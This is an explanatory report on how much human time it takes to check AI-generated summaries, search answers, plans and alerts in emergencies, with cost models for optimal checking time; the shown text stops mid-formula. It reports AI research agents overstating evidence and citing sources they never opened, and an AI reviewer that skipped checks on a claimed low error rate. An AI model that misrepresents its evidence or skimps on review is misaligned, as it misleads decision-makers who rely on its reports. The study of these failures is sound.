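# The work of checking AI-generated information when officials must decide quickly

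## What has to be checked when an AI tool informs an urgent decision?

Governments, armed forces and emergency services are beginning to use AI tools that summarise reports, answer questions using the web, raise alerts and propose plans. The tools produce results in seconds or minutes, but a person has to check whether they are right before anyone acts on them, and in an emergency that person has little time.

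In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), of the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered how such a tool might be used at the highest level of government. They wrote a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan and discussed it with experts on technology and on the region. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could set out military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know why the system recommended what it did and how its advice compared with that of the human specialists in the room. They treated its advice as one more opinion to weigh, and they still needed reasons to trust it.

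Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI systems help sort data but also produce more of it, and that decision-makers in a crisis would have to spend time weighing and authenticating the extra material. They also quote the opposite view from Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, who argued in 2023 that AI can speed up commanders' decisions and make them more accurate. The workshop cannot settle the matter, because the experts discussed an imaginary assistant and nobody measured how long anything took. The claim about where the time would go is a reasonable guess, but it needs measurements to support it.

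The quantity to measure is the verification burden, which is the human time and attention needed to establish whether AI output is sound enough to act on. Checking here means comparing the output with its sources, current facts or practical constraints. Correct output adds to this burden too, because people don't know it is correct until they check it.

This section covers output from AI tools that officials use themselves. Officials also have to check false images and videos that other people make, such as the fake arrest of Taiwan's president imagined at the workshop. When someone asks a chatbot what a video shows, both the video and the answer may need checking. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the chatbot Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv.

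### The tools and what they produce

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European scientists for the European Commission's emergency coordination centre, is a useful guide to the tools. It covers language models that draft situation reports, software that summarises social media posts or finds damaged buildings in satellite images, early warning systems for floods and droughts, systems that help handle emergency calls, and tools for planning evacuation routes and relief supplies. Some uses, especially weather forecasting and satellite analysis, are now routine, while others, such as autonomous AI agents that support decisions, are still experimental. The reviewers chose not to score individual products, partly because a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another.

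These tools produce four kinds of output that a person has to check. A summary may misrepresent its source or leave out something important. A search answer may cite a source that does not exist or does not support it. A proposed option may be impossible to carry out, and an alert may be a false alarm. Each output is a candidate answer, meaning a claim, lead, match, target or plan that a person must accept or reject.

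### Summaries

Recent evidence on AI summaries points more to overstatement than to invention. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots). Each system read web documents and wrote research reports on questions from four datasets. The researchers extracted each report's main conclusions and had two other AI agents search the documents it cited, one for evidence supporting each conclusion and the other for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant that the conclusion overstated its evidence enough to mislead.

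On every dataset, every system reached that mark on at least 22% of its conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol stayed below a third, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached it on around half, and Google's Gemini Deep Research ranged from 85% to 93%. Two people also scored 73 of the conclusions by hand, and one of them agreed with only about 62% of the AI judge's scores of 3 or more. The true shares may well be lower, but error by the AI judge probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between Sol and Gemini.

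The systems seem to reach misleading conclusions partly because they do not read the documents they cite. On one dataset, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers gave both systems the full documents and told them to match their wording to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell by more than half.

Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Peters and Chin-Yee compared about 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain overgeneralisations as summaries written by people. In an emergency, the same kind of error would turn "two of the three wells we tested were clean" into "the water is safe". A checker who only asks whether the field report mentions clean water will miss the error, because the report does mention it. The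 checker also has to compare the summary's scope and certainty with the report's, including which wells were clean and how sure the person who tested them was.

### Search answers

A search answer comes with links, which make it look easier to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes the full chain a checker would have to follow, from the claim to the citation, then to the passage in the source, and then to the reliability of the source. No current benchmark covers the whole chain, so error rates (the share of outputs with an error that matters) are available only for separate parts of it.

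Someone has to check that the pages an AI tool cites exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them models from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and were probably hallucinations, false information that a model generates and presents as fact. The archive misses some real pages, so the count of invented addresses is approximate. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found a lower share of invented addresses, 1–2% of those cited. They studied 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests with 1,000 prompts.

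Officials also need to check that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC ran 14 models on 130 research questions and had an AI judge compare each claim with the cited page. Among the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. An official who checks only that a link opens a page on the right topic could therefore easily accept a claim that the page doesn't support.

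The cited pages supported a smaller share of the stated facts when the models could search more. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. The method was strict, so a failed claim may still be true. A claim failed even if the cited page just didn't address it, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for all the uncited sentences before it. Newer models have come out since. But for someone with a deadline, a true claim with the wrong page cited is nearly as bad as a false one, because they have to find the support themselves.

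Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answers had support in pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. A further 15–20% or more matched nothing in the search results, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, appear to have become more accurate but harder to check. The AI start-up Oumi tested them in late 2025 and again in early 2026, using AI judges whose accuracy its staff had verified by hand. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the analysis covered 4,326 searches, and the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that a reader could not confirm from the links rose from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has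 "serious holes".

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing, and major accuracy errors in 20%. They worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in how chatbots treat their journalism. On the BBC's own questions, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% within the year.

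An official without a chatbot would probably use a search engine, whose results also need checking. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

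None of these percentages applies directly to a control room. Some count whole answers, while others count single claims or links, and no study here tested an emergency service's own tool on its own documents. The studies do show that nearly all links now open, and that problems tend to appear when someone reads the linked page.

### Proposed options and alerts

No document records whether a plan, such as one for next Tuesday's evacuation, will work, so the checker has to compare it with the constraints: vehicles, fuel, crew hours, road widths, the law, and other agencies' use of the same roads. Much of this is local knowledge that was never in the tool's data. Few measurements exist in this area, and some of them come from US Air Force planning trials.

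Sometimes checking the facts is not enough, because the answer also depends on the method. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* describes a comparison of two ways of ranking districts in Burkina Faso by how vulnerable their people are. One was an index that experts built from theory, and the other used a statistical method to find the pattern. Both used the same datasets, but many of the districts ranked most vulnerable by one were ranked least vulnerable by the other. An official with a list of where to send aid first could therefore confirm every input and still not know whether the list was any good. The Carnegie experts raised a similar concern when they asked how the assistant reached its options. The European reviewers add that human approval keeps people in control only if they can understand and question the advice.

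An alert is a narrower claim that something is happening at a particular place. Checking it means looking at the case itself, through a second sensor, a phone call or a visit. If nothing is there, the alert was a false positive. Cases are harder to classify when the sensor was right but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. The reviewers point out that a satellite image can show how far a flood extends, but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

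They also warn that AI models can be overconfident when conditions differ from the data they learned from. Crises are rare and often unlike earlier ones, so an alert's confidence score deserves the least trust when a hurried official would most like to rely on it. They therefore insist that people interpret any anomaly a system flags. The review found no evidence yet on how much human control each use in crisis management needs.

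### Is it still true?

For all four kinds of output, the checker needs the information's provenance, the record of where it came from and when someone last confirmed it. A summary can be faithful to a log that is six hours old, a search answer can quote a real page about a repealed rule, a plan can route buses over a bridge that closed at noon, and an alert can stay active after the event that triggered it has ended.

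Even in ordinary use, AI tools can give answers that are out of date or that apply to the wrong place. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that one error in the EBU's test was a ChatGPT answer naming Francis as the current pope several months after his death. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

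The wording of a fact doesn't show how old it is. SAPEA's reviewers suggest that human analysts may be better than AI at noticing when a change in the situation has made an earlier assessment invalid. Analysts can only do this if they have heard about the change.

### One page, twelve claims

An invented example shows how the work divides. At 06:40, with a river rising, an AI tool condenses sixty pages of overnight logs and messages into a one-page situation report for the duty officer. The report contains twelve claims.

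| Claim on the page | What the officer does | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| The river stood at 4.8 metres at 06:00 | Opens the live gauge | Seconds |
| It has risen 30 centimetres since 04:00 | Reads the same chart | Seconds |
| A flood warning covers the lower town | Opens the warning service's page | Seconds |
| High tide is at 09:12 | Opens the tide table | Seconds |
| Water has filled the ring-road underpass | Looks at the traffic camera | Seconds |
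| The sports-hall shelter holds 214 people | Rings the shelter manager | Phone call |
| It has room for 90 more | Asks in the same call | Same call |
| Residents have left the Mill Lane care home | Rings the home | Phone call |
| Pumping station 3 is running on its generator | Rings the water company | Phone call |
| Two rescue boats are free | Calls the boat crews | Phone call |
| Nobody is missing | Rings the police | Phone call |
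| The lower town can be empty before high tide | Works it out again from people, buses and roads | Longest |

The quick checks are quick because somebody maintains a live public record. Checking the six claims below them means phoning someone at the scene who knows the current answer, and that person may not pick up. The tool correctly copied the shelter figure from a log entry made at 23:00. The entry for the care home reads "evacuation requested", but the summary reports the move as completed. "Nobody is missing" means only that the sixty pages contained no report of a missing person. The last claim appears in no log. The tool put it together from several of the others, and it is false if the care home is still full.

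Small error rates add up on a page of twelve claims. If each claim has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. Nearly half of such pages would contain at least one error.

Suppose the officer makes every call and corrects every line. At 05:10 an engineer had sent a message that the generator at pumping station 3 had fuel until 08:00, more than an hour before high tide, but the tool left this out. The statement that the station is running on its generator is true and passes its check, and nothing on the page gives the officer a reason to ask about fuel. Checking the claims takes at most twelve look-ups, however long the logs are. Finding the omission means reading all sixty pages of logs, and the summary was meant to spare the officer that reading. Otherwise, the officer will learn about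 the fuel only if whoever answers the phone at the water company happens to mention it.

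## When is an AI answer worth checking, and for how long?

A duty officer facing a rising river cannot check every claim equally thoroughly, and the delay from some checks would do more harm than the errors they would catch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a way to work out which checks are worth making. The title comes from a story about the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

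Lijo, an independent researcher, begins with two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against the company filings behind it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saved 28 minutes but left two wrong figures that someone will have to deal with later. Whether the first analyst's extra time was worthwhile depends on how much trouble those figures would cause.

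### How long to look for an error that may not be there

The mathematics is older than AI. Bernard Koopman, who worked on search problems for the US Navy during the Second World War, described in 1946 what happens when someone looks steadily for a target with no idea where it is. In every equal stretch of time, the chance of not having found it yet shrinks by the same proportion. Lijo applies this to a person looking for an error in AI output. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

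1 − e^(−V/κ)

The search time, κ, is the average time a checker needs to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

The checker doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find. The chance that there is equals the tool's error rate, q. An error that the checker finds costs R minutes to repair. An escaped error, one that passes the check and reaches the decision, costs c minutes later on, often minutes of somebody else's time. On average, then, checking an output for V minutes costs this much in total:

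V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × c]

The best checking time is the V that makes this total smallest. To find it, consider what a little more checking buys after V minutes. The chance that an error is present and still unfound is q × e^(−V/κ). The checker finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth continuing as long as each minute saves more than a minute:

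q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1

Before any checking, V is zero and the condition reduces to q > κ/(c − R). The right-hand side is the threshold error rate, which Lijo writes as q†:

q† = κ/(c − R)

If the tool is wrong less often than this, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. If it is wrong more often, setting the two sides of the condition equal and solving for V gives the best checking time:

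V* = κ ln(q/q†)

Lijo's running example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to put right. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. For a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or 12.3 minutes. Without checking, officials would spend an average of 60 minutes per answer fixing errors. With the check, the average total falls to about 18 minutes, of which 12.3 are spent checking, about one repairing the errors found and about five fixing those that still escape.

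The next table applies the same formulas to less serious errors, more serious errors, and output that is harder to check, with R = 10 and a tool that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold, κ = 5 | Checking time, κ = 5 | Threshold, κ = 20 | Checking time, κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | None | 40% | None |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 12.3 min | 3.4% | 21.6 min |
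| 100 hours | 0.08% | 23.9 min | 0.33% | 68.0 min |

A rough guess at c, the loss from an error in minutes of staff time, is enough to use the formula in an emergency. Nobody can say how many minutes a flooded care home is worth, but the checking time depends on the logarithm of c, so multiplying c by ten adds about 12 minutes to the check when κ is 5. A wrong guess about κ matters more.

The first row also describes a checker who works with ten-hour errors but bears only a tenth of the loss. That person would sensibly skip the check, and the organisation would lose by it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a closely related model around this gap between worker and employer. The worker can do a task by hand, use an AI tool and check the result, or use the tool without checking. The worker and the employer weigh success against effort differently.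 Huang and colleagues proved that a tiny difference in how well workers spot errors can change which option they choose. Some workers in the model serve the employer worse with AI than without it, even though they know exactly how accurate the tool is and make no mistake in weighing success against their own effort.

### When the tool gets better

One might expect a more accurate tool to let fewer errors through. In Lijo's model it doesn't, as long as its error rate stays above the threshold. The example with ten-hour errors gives these figures:

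| Tool's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85 |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5 |

As errors become rarer, a sensible checker spends less time looking and misses a larger share of them. The larger share missed exactly offsets the fall in errors, so just as many mistakes get through. Each tenfold fall in the error rate, such as from 10% to 1%, cuts checking time by the same amount, κ × ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes here.

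The result depends on people shortening their checks as the tool improves. If the officer keeps checking for 12.3 minutes after the error rate has fallen to 1%, escaped errors drop to fewer than one in a thousand outputs. An organisation that cares more about errors than its staff's time could set a fixed checking time in its procedures to reduce escaped errors, giving up 11.5 minutes per output.

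A shorter search time reduces both the time spent checking and the number of errors that escape. If better links or clearer sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best check of the 10% tool would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and escaped errors would halve to 0.42 per hundred. Lijo lists this as a prediction that still needs testing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides some evidence in the same direction. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit, and reviewers must confirm that the paperwork meets a list of requirements. With an AI assistant, reviewers spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6%. However, they were checking court filings rather than AI output, and the time saving was not statistically clear for two of the requirements.

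### What overreliance costs

Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time but the checker believes the figure is 1%. Using the formula, the checker would spend less than a minute checking each output. Including the time saved by making fewer repairs, the checker would finish each output about 12 minutes sooner than a colleague who knew the true error rate. But 8.5 errors would escape per hundred outputs instead of 0.85. At ten hours lost per error, the extra errors would add an average of 46 minutes per output, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

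Lijo derives a general formula for the loss. If the checker underestimates the error rate by a factor m and still does some checking, the average loss is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The same formula covers excessive suspicion, where m is less than 1. A checker who thinks the tool is ten times worse than it is loses 7 minutes per output, about a fifth of what the overreliant checker loses. The loss is smaller because excessive checking wastes only the checker's time, while the errors that get through when someone checks too little do far more harm. Lijo concludes that if people are going to misjudge a tool, they should trust it too little rather than too much.

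### How many clean outputs justify not checking?

Under this threshold, people could stop checking a tool once it is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, but they would first have to establish that error rate, and a test score on other people's documents is not enough. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k outputs in a row are all sound is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q†, an auditor needs enough clean outputs in a row to push that chance below 5%. This takes about 3/q† outputs, or 352 in the example.

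Checking 352 outputs at 12.3 minutes each would take 72 hours. The real figure would be higher, because the rule assumes that the auditor finds every error, and a 12.3-minute check misses about 8% of them. A control room that needed one flood summary a week would take almost seven years to collect 352, and the supplier would probably have replaced the tool several times by then. The rule also applies only to outputs of the kind audited. A record built on ordinary wet winters is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a dam failure, and SAPEA's reviewers expect models to be overconfident in unusual emergencies.

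The requirement is much easier to meet where errors have minor consequences or the volume is high. With a threshold of 4.5%, about 67 error-free outputs are enough.

### Which results survive if the assumptions fail

Lijo assumes that an output contains at most one error that matters and that a repaired output is sound. The checker searches steadily, as in Koopman's formula, and decides in advance how long to check, choosing the time that minimises the expected total cost. The checker keeps reading until that time is up, even after finding an error. The model leaves out false alarms, in which the checker "corrects" something that was right.

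The exact figures depend most on the assumption that checkers find errors at a steady rate. Some errors are obvious at once and others emerge only after long study, so checkers may find errors faster at first or faster later on. When Lijo tried detection curves of both shapes, the logarithmic formula for checking time failed and the number of escaped errors varied as the tool changed. The finding about overreliance held up better, since Lijo proved that, for any detection curve, a checker who underestimates the error rate never takes longer or lets fewer errors through than one who estimates it correctly.

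If the checker stops at the first error found, the number of errors that escape the check no longer stays constant but rises slightly as the tool becomes more accurate. With a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, 0.60 errors escape per hundred outputs, compared with 0.77 at 10% and 0.84 at 2%.

The assumption of a single error doesn't hold for the flood page in the previous section, because it had twelve claims and some depended on others. An officer who catches one mistake on such a page has good reason to search the rest for longer, but the formula doesn't account for this. For an omission, such as the missing warning about the pump's fuel, κ is effectively infinite until the officer opens the logs.

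### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about people. The reviewer received short briefs, each containing nine financial figures from company filings and at most one planted error. It could look up one figure at a time in the original statements. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every figure saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

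When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it looked up every figure in every review and missed no errors. A search with only nine places to look can be complete, whereas Koopman's formula implies that some errors always slip through. Many checks in a control room can also be complete, such as taking a single reading from a live river gauge.

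Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the correct rate. In the prompt's units, checking took 21 fewer minutes per draft, but escaped errors added 135 minutes. The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the planted error, so errors got through only when it had not looked up such a line.

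Warning the reviewer barely helped. Lijo instructed it to treat statements about the tool's track record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment also shows that review can be a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, produced 140 briefs with no mistakes of its own. Adding a reviewer to it cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, took 3.2 times as long, and caught nothing. The study used only one reviewer model, which had its costs written into its instructions, and Lijo prepared the paper with substantial help from another Claude model. The results support the idea that a false belief about accuracy does harm by reducing effort, but they don't show how strongly people react to such a belief.

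### Adding the cost of waiting

Lijo's formulas count a minute of checking as one minute of the checker's time. In an emergency, the situation can also get worse while the checker works. This subsection extends the formulas to include that harm. The extension is not in Lijo's paper and nobody has tested it, so the figures are calculations rather than empirical findings.

Let d be the price of delay, meaning what each minute of waiting costs, counted in minutes of staff time. If four people stand idle until the check ends, d is 4. A minute of checking now costs 1 + d minutes, and so does a minute of repair, because the decision waits for both. The same steps as before give a new threshold:

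q† = κ(1 + d)/(c − R(1 + d))

The formula for the best checking time is the same except that it uses the new q†. In the running example with d = 4, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 4.5%. For a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 3.9, and escaped errors rise from 0.85 to 4.5 per hundred outputs. Once each minute of waiting does as much harm as losing nine minutes of staff time, the best checking time is zero.

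A four-minute check may be right in a crisis, even though it lets through five times as many errors as the same officer would accept on a quiet day. An investigator who later finds one of those errors can't tell from the short check alone whether the officer trusted the tool too much. That depends on what the officer had reason to believe about the tool's accuracy and the harm waiting would do.

Urgency can also reverse Lijo's advice to err on the side of distrust. With d = 4, an officer who thinks the 10% tool is wrong only 1% of the time skips the check and loses about 10 minutes per output on average, compared with the best choice. An officer who thinks the tool is always wrong checks for more than 15 minutes and loses about 35 minutes. The overreliant officer loses less because the skipped check would have been short anyway, while the suspicious officer's long check delays everyone.

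Huang and colleagues approached time pressure differently, by capping the effort a worker could spend. Some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer had time to. They were too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, so they accepted the tool's output unchecked, and the quality of their work fell. A service that expects AI to help most when time is short should therefore consider whether its staff could still do the job without the tool.

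### Ten minutes for three claims

In some emergencies, the harm from delay doesn't grow at a constant rate. Waiting may do almost no harm until the last bus has to leave, after which checking is no use. In that case, the officer has a fixed number of minutes to divide among the things to check. Koopman solved this kind of problem in 1957 for searchers dividing limited effort among several places.

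Three of the claims on the flood page are that the lower town can be empty before high tide, that two rescue boats are free, and that the shelter has room for 90 more people. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, and the errors would waste 600, 240 and 60 minutes respectively, the expected losses are 30, 12 and 3 minutes. In this example, the officer has ten minutes, κ is 5 for each claim, and repair time is small enough to ignore.

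Each minute of checking removes a fixed proportion of a claim's remaining loss, so checking helps most where the most loss remains. The officer should start with the evacuation claim and check it until its remaining loss falls from 30 to 12, which takes 4.6 minutes. The claim about the boats also has a remaining loss of 12, so the officer should then split the other 5.4 minutes equally between the two. In total, the officer spends 7.3 minutes on the evacuation claim, 2.7 on the boat claim, and none on the shelter claim.

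This leaves an expected loss of 17 minutes, compared with 45 if the officer checks nothing. Dividing the ten minutes equally among the three claims leaves an expected loss of 23 minutes, which is worse than the 19 left by spending all ten on the evacuation claim and ignoring the other two. The shelter claim would be worth checking only if the officer had more than 18 minutes.

The exact minutes depend on steady search, but a call to the boat crews either gets an answer or gets nothing, and half a call is no use. The order of checking is more dependable, because it follows from how likely each claim is to be wrong and how much harm it would do. Neither has much to do with where the claim appears on the page or how easy it is to check.

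### The break-even cost of an error

Field studies rarely report κ or c, but some report both time and errors. Lijo shows how to combine the two without agreeing on the cost of an error. Dividing the average time saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even cost, and the tool is worth using only where an error costs less than that. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes.

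Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so they would break even if each extra error took 47 minutes to discover and undo. Few emergency decisions are minor enough for someone to discover and undo a wrong answer faster than that.

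AI can also improve people's work while slowing them down. Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. A hospital might gladly accept the extra time, though a crowded emergency department might not. In several other experiments that Lijo reviewed, including one on professional writing, people with AI worked both faster and better.

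### How much faster is work after an expert has reviewed it?

The most detailed published figures on review time come from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as producing a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts compared AI deliverables with human ones without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released publicly, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess an AI version.

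Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much faster the work would go with AI. In one scenario, the expert reviews a single AI draft and does the task by hand if the draft is not good enough. In another, the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough. A speedup below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI.

| AI model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speed-up, AI drafting time only | Speed-up, one draft reviewed | Speed-up, repeated drafts reviewed |
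|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o wrote drafts fastest, but using it would have slowed the expert down, because reviewing a bad draft takes time and the expert must still do the work afterwards. GPT-5 was the most useful of the four models, although it was the slowest.

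The estimates are conservative in some respects. Patwardhan and colleagues count a draft as a failure unless graders preferred it to the expert's own work, although many losing drafts were usable, and they assume that a failed draft has to be redone from scratch. The 109 minutes come from graders who were comparing deliverables, so reviewing a single draft might take less time. But Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that the reviewer misses nothing, and they don't account for the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Graders judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts would be catastrophic if used, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm.

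Lijo recalculated the GPT-5 figure without the assumption about redoing failed drafts. If fixing a failed draft takes anywhere from no time to a full redo, using one reviewed draft speeds up the task by a factor of between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit does not depend on accuracy. If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing every output, even a perfect tool that answered instantly could make a 404-minute task at most 3.7 times faster.

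AI models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The 39% for GPT-5 leaves out ties, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If every draft that won or tied were usable, and drafting and review took as long as before, a single reviewed draft would make the work about 2.3 times as fast. Review would take most of the remaining time, so speeding it up would now help more than improving the drafts.

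In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' comments by type of failure, and factual errors came up in only 2–3% of samples for each of four models. The graders were judging overall quality, not checking facts, so they probably missed some errors. Whether a rate of 2–3% justifies a check depends on how hard the errors are to find. For ten-hour errors, it is well above the threshold if κ is 5 minutes and below it if κ is 20 minutes.

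In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), Liang argues that automatic checks can reduce human effort. A programmer can run a test suite and let the AI tool correct its own mistakes. But a person has to read a standard report even when the tool wrote it without difficulty, so human effort on such reports grows in proportion to the amount of work. Most output in a control room is more like the report, because no test suite can establish whether the residents of Mill Lane have left.

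### Software developers, then and now

People who use AI tools can badly misjudge how much time they save. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

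The trial cannot show that checking cancels out the benefits of AI, though it is often cited as proof. It compared total times and did not isolate the time spent checking. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the 19% increase applies to a typical task, while total hours rose by 24%. With a stricter method for such a small group, the range of plausible values for the 19% just includes zero. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Developers using AI spent longer fixing work that a reviewer had sent back, 14.9 minutes compared with 9.7 without AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

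The trial is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) ran a second one from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first trial (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand.

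METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high. METR warns that people may overstate both speed and value. Its staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been about their own speed, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group surveyed.

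## Why can the burden grow faster than the volume of output?

The calculations so far are for a checker who can start on each output immediately. When an AI tool produces a steady stream, new outputs have to wait while the checker finishes earlier ones. Doubling the number of outputs doubles the checking time, but each output may wait many times as long. The checking time can also grow faster than the number of outputs, because missed errors create extra work later, and because real cases often make up a smaller share of what a tool flags when it searches more widely.

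### How long outputs wait

The load on a checker is the number of items that arrive in an hour multiplied by the minutes each one takes to check. If eight items arrive and each takes six minutes, the load is 48 minutes an hour. One checker has 60 minutes, so utilisation is 48/60, or 80%. At 12 items an hour, the load is 72 minutes. The checker finishes ten, and the backlog grows by two items every hour until fewer items arrive or another checker helps.

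Items also wait when utilisation is below 1, because they arrive at irregular intervals and some take much longer to check than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, applied to AI-assisted work a formula that the mathematicians Pollaczek and Khinchine worked out in the early 1930s. If items arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the average wait before the checker starts on one is

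ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × t

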